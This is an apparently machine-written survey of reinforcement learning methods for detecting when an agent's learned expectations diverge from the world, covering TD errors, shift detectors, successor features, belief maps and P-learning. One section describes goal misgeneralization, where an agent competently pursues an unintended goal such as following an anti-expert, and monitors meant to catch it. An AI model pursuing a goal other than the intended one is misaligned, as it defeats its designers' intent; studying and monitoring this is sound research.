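# Detecting gaps between what an agent expects and what the world will do

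## What a model-free agent expects, and what counts as a gap

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The current state, the action and the next state make up one transition. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities that govern which state comes next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

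Most methods discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so agents have a slight incentive to take fewer steps. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards from a given step onward, and a value function is the agent's estimate of that return. V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

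### Values and the temporal-difference error

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that come after it. The Bellman equation puts this into symbols:

V(s) = average of ( r + γ V(s′) )

Q(s, a) = average of ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) )

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. The average covers everything that may happen next, weighted by probability. For the best possible policy, a′ is the action with the highest Q.

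Murphy illustrates this with a toy world of three squares in a column, where the agent can move up or down. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent steps down from the bottom square, and with no reward if it steps up from the top one. With γ = 0.9, the best policy always moves down, so V is 1 at the bottom, 0.9 in the middle and 0.81 at the top. In the middle square, Q is 0.9 for down and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for up.

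After each step the agent can check its estimate against what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

When the agent moves down from the middle square, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Suppose a fault reverses the controls after training. The agent chooses down but lands on the top square, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The negative δ means the outcome was worse than the agent's values predicted. During training, the agent would correct V(s) by a small fraction of δ. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the middle square would drop from 0.9 to about 0.883. A deployed agent has often stopped learning, but an engineer can still compute and monitor δ at every step.

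A large δ alone is weak evidence of a fault. When rewards or transitions are random, individual errors scatter around zero even if every value is exact, and early in training the errors are large because the values are still wrong.

The update needed only one observed transition, not a table of where each action leads. Methods that learn this way are called model-free. Some learn only Q, some adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). A model-based agent instead learns the dynamics and the reward function and works out its policy from them, for instance by searching ahead. Murphy's argument for learning a model is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy.

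### What a single value leaves open

It is therefore shorthand to say that a model-free agent "expects" something. For the middle square, the agent stores the number 0.9 but not which square comes next, and many different futures are consistent with that number.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. The best achievable value of any position is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path out. Two positions four steps from the exit have the same value, so an action's Q-value cannot show which of the two the action leads to. Different dynamics can produce identical values and best policies, a problem known as value equivalence.

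Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, have a smaller example. From a starting state, two actions lead to two different junctions. Each junction has one exit that pays 2 and one that pays 1, and there is no discounting. A trained agent values the start at 2, and nobody can tell from that 2 which junction the agent will pass through. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method can, in general, recover the expected outcome from an ordinary agent's values after training. Someone has to record it while the agent learns. (Successor features, which sum up the features of the states an agent expects to meet, are one such record.)

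That conclusion is too strong for some agents. The ambiguity in both examples comes from ties, and an agent with values for several goals has fewer ties because two positions equally far from one exit will usually lie at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues prove that a rich enough set of goals removes the ambiguity. They also treat a set of dynamics as one possible belief of the agent about its world if it satisfies the Bellman equation together with the agent's values and policy, which makes it compatible with how the agent behaves. An implicit prediction is a claim of this sort about future states. It follows from the agent's values, activations or behaviour, although nobody trained the agent to state it.

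The temporal-difference error, δ, is computed from values, so it cannot distinguish between positions that have the same value. If a fault puts the agent in the wrong position and that position happens to have the value the agent expected, δ is zero.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who call an agent "surprised" may have any of three measurements in mind. The column of squares with reversed controls pulls them apart.

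Suppose a researcher recovers from the agent's values its prediction that down leads from the middle square to the bottom one. The agent chooses down and arrives at the top. The agent's implicit prediction was wrong, and only this kind of failure is an expectation gap in the strict sense. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the world has changed since training. Yau and colleagues list several other reasons why what an agent has learned to expect can differ from what a simulation of its behaviour produces: chance in the environment, systematic biases in the learning method, and the reuse of stored experience during training.

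Many detectors measure the errors of a separate network, which an engineer trains on recorded transitions to predict the next state. The detector raises an alarm when a prediction is wrong, without using the agent's values. If the engineer had trained the network after the controls were reversed, the network would correctly predict the top square, and the detector would raise no alarm even though the agent's own expectation failed at every step.

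The separate model's error is hard to interpret even as a measure of change in the world. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large error may come from an abnormal transition, but also from a situation with several normal outcomes, a network that is too small, or an action whose effects are hard to learn. A small error can also mislead, because an agent may enter states it has never seen where each step is still predictable. Mittag and colleagues added a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action to cover that case, but it brought no discernible benefit in their tests.

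We can also compare the agent's values with a model's without taking a step in the world. Under a model that reflects the reversed controls, choosing down is worth 0.729, while the agent's Q is still 0.9. At least one of these values must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the difference of 0.171. Agreement wouldn't prove that the values are right either, because an agent and a model that both learned before the fault would share the same wrong value of 0.9.

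### Where a shift can enter

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four parts of an environment that can differ: the starting state, the dynamics, the reward function, and the agent's observations of the state. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls coping with changed dynamics alone "dynamics generalisation" and coping with a changed reward alone "task generalisation".

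These shifts leave different traces. When a camera slips, the world behaves as before, but the agent's observations of it are wrong. When a joint wears out, the agent still reads the state correctly, but the same command has a different effect. When the reward changes, every transition may still match what the agent's values imply, so a monitor that checks only next states won't detect the change.

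How easily a detector finds a shift depends heavily on the kind of shift. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault introduced a third of the way into the flight. The table gives the best detector's average result for six of these faults.

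| Fault | What changes | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the sensors | Observations | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | Observations | 0.697 |
| Engine command sticks | Execution of actions | 0.919 |
| Every movement is scaled up | Dynamics | 0.927 |
| Scaling grows over 200 steps | Dynamics | 0.869 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | Dynamics | 0.636 |

The late readings are hard to detect because their values are ordinary, just out of date. None of the nine faults directly changes the reward.

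### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent may also fail under a shift without losing any of its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for visiting the right next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot was often present and visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot, and this worked very well.

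The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the anti-expert and incurred repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moves at random, even though its observations included its past rewards, which it could have used to detect the problem. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

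An agent that follows the anti-expert shows goal misgeneralization, which means that in new situations it competently pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. If the agent gets stuck instead, its skill has failed to carry over, which is called capability misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first formalized the distinction. They compare how probable the agent's path is under policies that optimize a reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, with how probable it is under policies that optimize nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets low reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher on average. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further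 tuning would get it to do the task. An agent that purposefully does the wrong thing because it can no longer do the right thing would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but not Shah and colleagues'. Neither definition requires a goal to be explicitly represented inside the network.

According to Langosco and colleagues, the problem can arise only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy is correlated with reward during training but not later. In their CoinRun experiment, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and when they moved it, the agent still ran to the right. Both conditions are very common, but they are far from sufficient.

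The two failures map only loosely onto two kinds of gap. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to an understanding of the dynamics, and goals to the reward function. On that reading, wrong predictions about states would point to failing skill, and wrong predictions about reward to a wrong goal. The sphere agent fits this reasonably well. It walks and steers as it did in training, and if its value function had come to associate following a partner with reward, each wrong sphere would produce a negative temporal-difference error. But flipping the agent's view ruined its competence without changing the dynamics or the reward. The anti-expert test also changed only the partner, not what earned reward. A shift like this reveals a wrong goal that the agent has already learned.

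### What an early warning has to achieve

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed agents to detect goal misgeneralization, ideally before it becomes catastrophic. In the usual set-up, a detector produces a score at each step, and an alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold that engineers have set using normal runs. If a fault begins at step 100, the alarm sounds at step 110 and the robot falls at step 150, the detection delay is 10 steps and the lead time is 40. An alarm at step 155 would still count as detecting the fault, but it would come too late to warn of the fall.

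A detector can have a high AUROC without giving useful warning, because its scores may rise over time for reasons unrelated to danger. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector reached a raw AUROC of 0.90 by comparing late steps with early ones, but its AUROC fell to 0.54 against clean flights at the same time steps.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, found a related flaw in tests of robot monitors. They tested a clock that reads no sensors and sounds an alarm once a run has lasted long enough. On PushT, a pushing task, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm) was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for a real monitor. The clock could separate failures from successes just by waiting, because successful runs stopped at success and every failed run lasted to the 38-step limit. On a score that penalizes late alarms,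 the clock got 0.525 and the monitor 0.554. Li and colleagues therefore want any claim of early warning to be based on a reviewed time for when the failure began and on how much lead time the alarm actually gave.

The monitor that did worse than the clock comes from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), which studies robots trained to imitate demonstrations. The paper is still right that a pure novelty detector goes off in any unfamiliar situation, including those the robot can handle. Its monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the same point about neural networks in general. They would judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, since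 the monitor that is best at detecting novelty may not be the best at catching errors.

"Early" also needs a definition. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) counts an alarm as early if it comes before the quickest successful run would have finished, so an early alarm may still come too late to prevent the failure. In one robot test suite, a monitor that keeps learning after deployment gave early alarms on 48% of failing runs, against 39% for a frozen version, and gave fewer early false alarms.

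A long lead time is also of little use if the alarm sounds too often. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a monitor on a robot policy whose camera view was partly blocked. One version had a lead time of 405 steps, but its AUROC was 0.604 and it raised about seven separate warnings per run.

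## A blackjack agent that records the outcomes it expects

An agent that stores only values does not record which states it expects to reach. It can also learn how often it expects to visit each state. Researchers call this record the successor representation.

### Counting expected visits

For a starting state s and any other state x, the successor representation M(s, x) is the discounted number of visits to x that the agent can expect if it follows its policy from s. A visit k steps ahead counts γ^k, exactly as a reward would. The numbers obey a Bellman equation of their own:

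M(s, x) = average of ( 1[s = x] + γ M(s′, x) )

The term 1[s = x] equals 1 if s is the state x and 0 otherwise, so the current visit counts in full. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses this convention. *Predictive representations*, a review by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), starts counting at the next state instead, which changes the values but not the idea.

A thousand states already need a million entries. Successor features shrink the record by replacing states with a short list of features, φ, such as "holding the key" or "close to the wall". For each feature, the agent learns the discounted total it expects to meet:

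ψ(s, a) = average of ( φ(s, a) + γ ψ(s′, a′) )

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the values follow at once:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The value is the sum of the expected totals, each multiplied by its weight. When each state has its own feature, successor features are the same as the successor representation, and w is the list of rewards.

The agent can learn ψ from single transitions, with no model of the dynamics. Its error after a step is φ(s, a) + γ ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). This error has one component per feature, whereas the ordinary temporal-difference error is a single number. *CrossBFM* (2026), which applies a continuous version of the idea to humanoid robots, describes the factorization as separating how a policy moves from how much reward it gains. This separation helps in detecting expectation gaps because the agent's estimate of how the policy moves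 can be wrong while its estimate of the reward looks fine.

### A corridor with a changed exit

An agent walks from room A to room B to room C, where the episode ends. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent starting in A expects 1 discounted visit to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. After training, someone changes the exit from B so that it leads to room D, where the episode also ends.

| Room | Expected visits from A | Visits after the change | Gap |
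|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| D | 0 | 0.81 | +0.81 |

Suppose C gives a reward of 1, D gives 0.5, and the other rooms give nothing. The agent then values the start at 0.81 when it is really worth 0.405, and a check on values alone would find the discrepancy. If D also gives 1, the two entries cancel and the value gap is zero. The agent still ends up in the wrong room, but its value for the start is accurate, so the error shows only in the vector of visits.

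Computing that table required knowledge of the new building, but the agent can only observe its own steps. When it moves from A to B, as expected, every component of the error is zero. When it leaves B, it expects C but arrives in D, so the error is −0.9 for C and +0.9 for D, assuming it has met D before and knows that episodes end there. The agent is already in D when this error appears, so if D is a pit, the lead time is zero. If the pit is ten steps beyond D, an alarm on entering D leaves ten steps to act. To get a warning while the agent is still in A, someone has to compare its record with an up-to-date model of the corridor.

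Chance makes these errors noisy, as it does the ordinary temporal-difference error. Suppose the exit from B had always led to C with probability 0.8 and to D with probability 0.2. A perfectly accurate record from B would then hold 0.72 for C and 0.18 for D, but every walk would still produce an error. The error for each room would be 0.18 in size when the agent reaches C and 0.72 when it reaches D. A monitor therefore needs many walks to distinguish a rebuilt corridor from chance.

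### Writing the record during training

Yau and colleagues wanted such a record as an explanation of what an agent is trying to bring about. Their "belief map", H(s, a), has an entry for every state and action that may follow once the agent takes action a in state s. They added it to Q-learning, a standard method that moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Whenever a transition changes an entry of Q, the same transition changes the matching entry of H:

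H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α ( 1ₛₐ + γ H(s′, m) − H(s, a) )

Here α is the learning rate, m is the action with the highest Q in the next state, and 1ₛₐ is an array with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The agent never uses H to choose an action, so H doesn't affect its behavior.

The map would be worthless as an explanation if it drifted away from the values that drive the agent. Yau and colleagues prove that it does not, provided that both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Let R be the array of rewards. They call H consistent with Q if H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a) for every state and action. At the start both sides are zero. Now suppose the equality holds before some update. The new H(s, a) is a mixture of the old H(s, a), with weight 1 − α, and 1ₛₐ + γ H(s′, m), with weight α. Multiplying by R turns the old H(s, a) into the old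 Q(s, a), turns 1ₛₐ into the reward r, and turns H(s′, m) into Q(s′, m). The result is

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ Q(s′, m) )

which is exactly the new Q(s, a). The equality therefore survives every update. It holds halfway through training, when both tables are still wrong, and this is what makes the map interesting here, because it preserves the agent's mistakes. Similar proofs cover Monte Carlo control, which learns from whole episodes, and double Q-learning, which keeps two tables to avoid overestimating.

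If H starts from random numbers instead, the equality fails at first, although H still approaches the true visit counts. The proof's first step therefore fails for deep networks, which always start from random weights. The second step is doubtful too, because one update to a network shifts its output for many states at once. For deep agents, Yau and colleagues train a second network to produce the map and offer no guarantee. They say the maps remain informative but warn that a wrongly attributed intention could lead people to "correct" an agent in unnecessary or harmful ways.

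### The agent that expected to go bust

In blackjack, the player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer. Drawing is called hitting, stopping is called sticking, and a player who passes 21 goes bust and loses. Yau and colleagues used a simplified game with an endless supply of cards and only these two moves. The dealer's hidden cards make the reward random, which the proof does not cover, so they added four end states (bust, won, drew, lost) with a fixed reward for each. They trained an agent on 500,000 hands without discounting (γ = 1), so each entry in the map is an expected number of visits, and the entry for an end state is the probability of finishing there.

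The map for a well-trained agent makes sense to anyone who knows the game. Holding 10 against a dealer's 7, the agent expects that if it hits, it will keep hitting until its total is high. The map peaks at 20 because tens and face cards all count as ten.

They then trained another agent on a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the agent reuses to learn. This agent plays badly, sticking too early because it overestimates how often hitting will lead to a bust, as its map shows. In the published example, the player has 7 and the dealer shows 5. No single card can take a 7 past 21, so the busts this agent expects must come from later hits. Yau and colleagues show the comparison as heat maps and give neither the buffer size nor the probabilities, so it is hard to say how large the error was.

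The alternative is forward simulation, in which a researcher runs the trained policy many times and records where it goes. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) used this kind of simulation to explain agents' choices. A simulated game deals cards at their real odds, so simulating the badly trained agent would show that it sticks early and how that hurts its results. It would not show that the agent overestimates its risk of going bust, because that overestimate exists only in what the agent learned.

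This is an expectation gap in the strict sense. The cards haven't changed and the agent is trying to win, but the agent learned from an unrepresentative sample. The warning can also come much earlier than in the corridor, because the error in the map can be found before the agent plays a hand, though this requires knowing the odds of the game.

### Is the record worth keeping?

Peer reviewers doubted that the map was useful. One objected that simulating an agent is easy and asked what the map adds. The researchers replied with an early version of the example above, in which a small, biased buffer had led an agent to expect that hitting on 15 always gives 20. With real cards, that happens one time in thirteen, and the player goes bust seven times in thirteen. The researchers argued that a simulation shows the system's real behaviour, so it gives no insight into what went wrong in training.

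The reviewer liked the idea but objected that the example showed only that one can engineer such a case, not that the problem arises in realistic settings, though the reviewer thought it probably does. The objection still applies because the published paper has only the one badly trained agent.

The same reviewer pointed out that an engineer who still has the training data can estimate the odds from it and simulate the agent in a model built on those odds. If the buffer contains a single hit on 15, and the card was a 5, the simulated hit will give 20 every time, just as the agent's map does. For an agent with a table of values that has learned all it can from a fixed buffer, the two methods should agree. Simulation inside a learned model, which researchers have also tried with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, could then replace the map. The map is more useful than simulation when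 the data are gone, or when the agent stopped learning before it had absorbed them.

Another reviewer asked how to check that the maps show what an agent intends, and suggested using them to change its behaviour. The researchers pointed to the consistency proof and their numerical checks of it. That answer is weaker than it looks, because if C and D give the same reward, a map that predicts C and a map that predicts D both multiply out to the correct Q. A better reason to trust the belief map is that it was updated on the same transitions as the values, in the same order and with the same weights.

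### Cartpole and taxi

A further experiment, in cartpole, shows how a gap can be misread. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues sorted the cart's and the pole's positions and speeds into 162 coarse bins, and the agent saw only the bin it was in. The Q-table they recovered from the belief map matched the agent's own table except for rounding errors, but the map did not match a forward simulation. The simulator is deterministic, so the same start always gives the same run, while the map spread the agent's expectations over many bins. Yau and colleagues attribute this difference to the coarse bins. Each bin covers many exact states with different futures, so the agent is uncertain where the simulator is not. The environment had not changed and the agent was pursuing the right goal, so a monitor that treated every difference between map and simulation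 as a fault would have raised a false alarm.

The taxi agent picks up a passenger on a small grid and drives them to a destination. Early in a trip, its map overlays several possible routes, out and back. As the trip goes on, these narrow to the single shortest path. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one shows what the agent expects its choice to change. At one point, the agent's values were 7.71 for driving east and 7.08 for driving south, and the maps showed two separate routes, which Yau and colleagues describe as equally good. In another position, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

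A full belief map also takes a lot of memory. In the taxi problem, with 500 states and 6 actions, the agent stores 3,000 values, but the map would need 3,000 × 3,000 entries, or nine million. Yau and colleagues accept that the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. They propose recording concepts that people understand instead of raw states, so that a chess program could explain a move by citing the pinned knight it expects later. A map over concepts would in effect be a set of successor features.

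### Why the values alone are not enough

The agent keeps these records because a finished Q-table is not enough to recover the outcomes it expects. Yau and colleagues prove this for any environment with more than one best policy, using their example of two equally good junctions. One agent may settle on the first junction and another on the second, depending on how ties were broken, but both end up with the same table. Any procedure that reads only the table must give the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong about one of them.

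The argument also rules out training a machine-learning system on the histories of earlier agents to predict what a new agent with similar values will do. Longer chains of junctions make the ambiguity worse, because more and more distant outcomes could account for the same number.

But the proof shows only that no procedure can correctly reconstruct the expectations of every agent, which is weaker than the theorem as stated. A reviewer pointed out that this is only a counterexample, and the researchers conceded that correct reconstruction is sometimes possible. For example, if the best exit of the first junction were worth 3 instead of 2, and every action had only one possible outcome, then an action worth 3 would have to lead to the first junction and an action worth 2 to the second. Later researchers recovered transitions from a finished agent in the same way, using its values for many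 different goals to break ties.

### Why the record goes stale

The successor representation was invented to handle only changes in reward. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as a compilation of the transition probabilities. It holds the totals and discards the individual steps. If C's reward changes, the agent corrects one weight and immediately has the right value for A, at least for its existing policy. But if the exit from B changes, every total that passes through B is wrong, and the agent has no list of transitions from which to recompute them.

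The corridor shows how slow the repair is. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first walk into D lowers B's expected visits to C from 0.9 to 0.81. A's entry for C stays at 0.81, because the agent had already left A when it unexpectedly reached D. The second walk lowers A's entry only to 0.8019, although the true figure is zero.

People show a milder form of the same weakness. In an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017), which Carvalho and colleagues recount, participants learned two sequences of images, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with the payoffs swapped for some participants and the routes to the payoffs swapped for others. Either way, the start of the second sequence was now the better choice. A learner that relies on stored successor states would choose correctly after the payoff swap but not after the route swap, because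 it never revisited the starting images. People adapted to both changes, but significantly better to the payoff swap.

To test whether people simply learn routes more slowly than rewards, the researchers let participants choose their own path and then made a previously poor outcome valuable. Although only the rewards had changed, people did about as badly as they had with crossed routes. This fits the idea that people use a stored record, because an agent that avoids a place has little or no record of going there. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes the same difficulty in artificial agents, where states that used to be uninteresting may matter after costs or rewards change.

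Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with a model of the world. Geerts and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account that needs no model. If a learner tracks how its predictions for different states vary together, correcting one prediction can partly correct those for states it has not revisited. The experiment cannot show which account is right, but stored predictions are central to both.

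Rats seem to work in a similar way. De Cothi and colleagues (2022) put rats in a real maze and people in a virtual one, both built on a ten-by-ten grid, and blocked off different sections to create a series of 25 layouts. They compared the routes with those of three artificial learners. The learner with a successor representation matched both species best. It adjusted to each new layout over several trials, faster than the model-free learner but slower than the model-based one.

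A stale record is a defect in an agent, but a monitor can use it, because a frozen record keeps producing the same error at B for as long as the exit is wrong. If the agent keeps learning, the error fades whether or not D is an acceptable place to end up. A similar fading happens in the brain. Carvalho and colleagues review evidence that dopamine neurons, long known for signalling unexpected reward, also respond when an animal gets a different reward of equal value, as in the corridor when D is worth as much as C. Stalnaker and colleagues (2019) could identify the reward from the activity of groups of these neurons, but the information disappeared as the animals got used to the switch.

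The model by Geerts and colleagues treats a large error as a sign that the animal is somewhere new, and starts a separate predictive map for the new context. The size of error needed to trigger this depends on how certain the old map is. Soon after training, certainty is high, so an unfamiliar room produces a large error. After a long delay, the same room produces a smaller error, and the model may classify it as the old one. Engineers could also adjust their thresholds for certainty, since a fixed threshold does not account for how well the agent knew the original place.

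### Few monitors so far

Almost all work on successor features since 2025 has been about helping agents adapt. There seems to be no published monitor that uses errors in these features to raise an alarm while an agent is in use.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, address changed transitions most directly. They observe that the usual frameworks assume the same transition probabilities in every task, and add a second set of weights to describe the dynamics. They also prove a limit on how much performance the agent can lose, which loosens as the old and new dynamics become more different. In a grid world with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, their agent reached 93.6% policy accuracy, against 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method. However, the method takes the weights for the new dynamics as an input, so it adapts the agent to a change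 that someone has already described. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) comes closer to detection because its model has to infer the dynamics as a hidden context, but the purpose is again to adapt.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) comes closest to providing a monitoring tool. Its agents learn in changing environments, either a set of rooms where the floor becomes more or less slippery or simulated bodies whose mass changes every ten episodes. Each agent learns several sets of successor features, some quick to change and some slow, and the paper measures how much the agent uses each set. A sudden shift towards the fast sets might well indicate that the world is changing, but the paper uses the measurement to understand how the agent learns and does not test it as an alarm.

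Another drawback of a discounted total is that it does not show when anything is due to happen. Two explanation methods address this. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, alter the value estimate so that it predicts each of the next N rewards separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does something similar for events as well as rewards. Predictions for specific time steps are easier to check. If the agent expects a reward in three steps and none arrives, an observer can see the mismatch without having to separate it from everything else in the total.

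*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that could affect a monitor built from successor features. A network that learns its features from raw images by reducing the successor-feature error can do so by giving every image the same features. With γ = 0.9, for example, if every feature is 1 and every expected total is 10, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 on every transition, including the one from B to D. The paper's method avoids this collapse by also requiring the features to predict reward. However, this brings back some of the earlier blindness, because the network need not give different features to two rooms that have the same reward and lead to the same rewards.

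## Recovering a world model from the values of a robot-arm agent

The blackjack agent had to record its expectations while it learned, but Letcher and colleagues recover expectations after training from agents that kept no record of them. Their agents take a goal as part of their input and learn a separate set of values, Q(s, a, g), for each goal. The recovery method is called P-learning, after the usual symbol for transition probabilities.

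Q-learning adjusts an agent's values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for a given world. P-learning instead keeps the agent's values, policy and reward function fixed, and adjusts a candidate set of transitions until the same equation holds. The agent takes no further steps in its environment during P-learning.

### Solving for the transitions

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. For each state s′ where it might land, define

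M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g)

This is what landing in s′ is worth under goal g: the reward for arriving plus the discounted value of being there. The researcher knows the reward function and can compute V from Q and the policy, so M holds no unknowns. The Bellman equation says that Q(s, a, g) is the average of M over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Each goal supplies one equation of this kind, and together they form a linear system:

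M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state. P(s, a) is the unknown list of probabilities, one per state, and Q(s, a) is the list of the agent's values for that action, one per goal. Each state-action pair has its own system, but all the systems share the same M.

In a small world, P-learning starts from a guess and repeats the update

P ← P − α Mᵀ ( M P − Q )

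The bracket measures how far the guess is from reproducing the agent's values. Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns swapped, distributes that error over the states, and α is the step size. Letcher and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the updates converge to

P∞ = M⁺ Q + ( I − M⁺ M ) P₀

Here I is the identity matrix and P₀ is the initial guess. M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when M has none. The first term contains what the agent's values determine, and the second fills in what they leave open with part of the guess. If no column of M is a linear combination of the others, the second term is zero and the guess doesn't affect the result.

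This update does not guarantee that the probabilities stay positive or add up to 1. A researcher can convert the result back to valid probabilities after each step, or use a neural network whose output layer produces only valid probabilities. Large or continuous worlds require a network anyway, which replaces the table and is trained to reduce the same mismatch.

### Two rooms with the same value

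A hall has a west room on its left and an east room on its right, and each room has a door to the street. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the street, which ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Both rooms are one step from the street, so M is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for each. The agent's value for going left from the hall is also 0.9. To keep the example small, suppose we already know that going left leads to one of the two rooms. The system is then a single equation:

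0.9 p(west) + 0.9 p(east) = 0.9

Any two probabilities that add up to 1 solve the equation, which is another example of value equivalence. If P-learning starts from 50–50, the mismatch is zero and the guess never changes. The same happens if it starts from 80–20.

Now give the agent a second goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the west room. M is 1 for the west room. From the east room the agent would need two steps, back to the hall and then left, so V is 0.9 there and M is 0.81. Its value for going left from the hall is 1. This adds a second equation:

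1 p(west) + 0.81 p(east) = 1

Only p(west) = 1 and p(east) = 0 satisfy both. The update finds this solution, but slowly. Starting from 50–50 with α = 0.5, it gives 0.55 and 0.54 after the first step, which add up to more than 1. It takes about 900 steps to get within 0.01 of the solution.

The two columns of M, (0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0.81), are so similar that the search is slow and the answer is sensitive to small errors in the values. If the agent had learned 0.95 instead of 1 for going left under the second goal, the solution would be 0.74 for west and 0.26 for east, instead of 1 and 0. The error bound that Letcher and colleagues prove shows the same sensitivity, since it multiplies the error in the values by the size of M⁺, which is large when columns nearly coincide.

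A researcher who knows that the world is deterministic can skip the equations and pick the state whose column is closest to the agent's values. The flawed values (0.9, 0.95) are 0.05 away from the west room's column and 0.14 away from the east room's, so the method still picks the correct room.

None of this contradicts the impossibility proof by Yau and colleagues, which concerns agents with one table of values for a single task, like ours before it had a second goal. P-learning also takes the policy as an input. When two actions have equal values in the table, the policy determines which one the agent will choose.

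Changing the discount factor instead of adding a second goal doesn't break the tie, since both rooms remain one step from the street. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that, in some worlds, even the values for every policy and discount factor don't determine the transitions if there is only one reward function. For example, if three dead ends give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step forever, an action that leads to each of them a third of the time has the same value as an action that always leads to the one with reward 1, for every policy and discount factor.

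The idea of inferring transitions from values is older than P-learning. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranged the Bellman equation for deterministic worlds and looked up the next state by its value. Adamczyk suggested using other value functions to narrow the list when several states share that value. *World Value Functions* (2022) inferred transitions from values for many goals and used them to help the agent plan while it was still learning. Early in training this made learning worse, because the values still implied wrong transitions, which are the errors that a method for detecting expectation gaps should find.

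### How many goals are enough

The answer depends mostly on how random the world is. These are the conditions under which Letcher and colleagues prove that exact values determine the transitions uniquely:

| World | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | One, for almost every reward function |
| Finite, at most N possible outcomes per action | N − 1 if the possible outcomes are known, otherwise 2N − 1 |
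| Finite, any outcome possible | As many as there are states, for almost every set of reward functions |
| Continuous, deterministic | A finite number for some smooth rewards; goals covering the whole space for all-or-nothing rewards |
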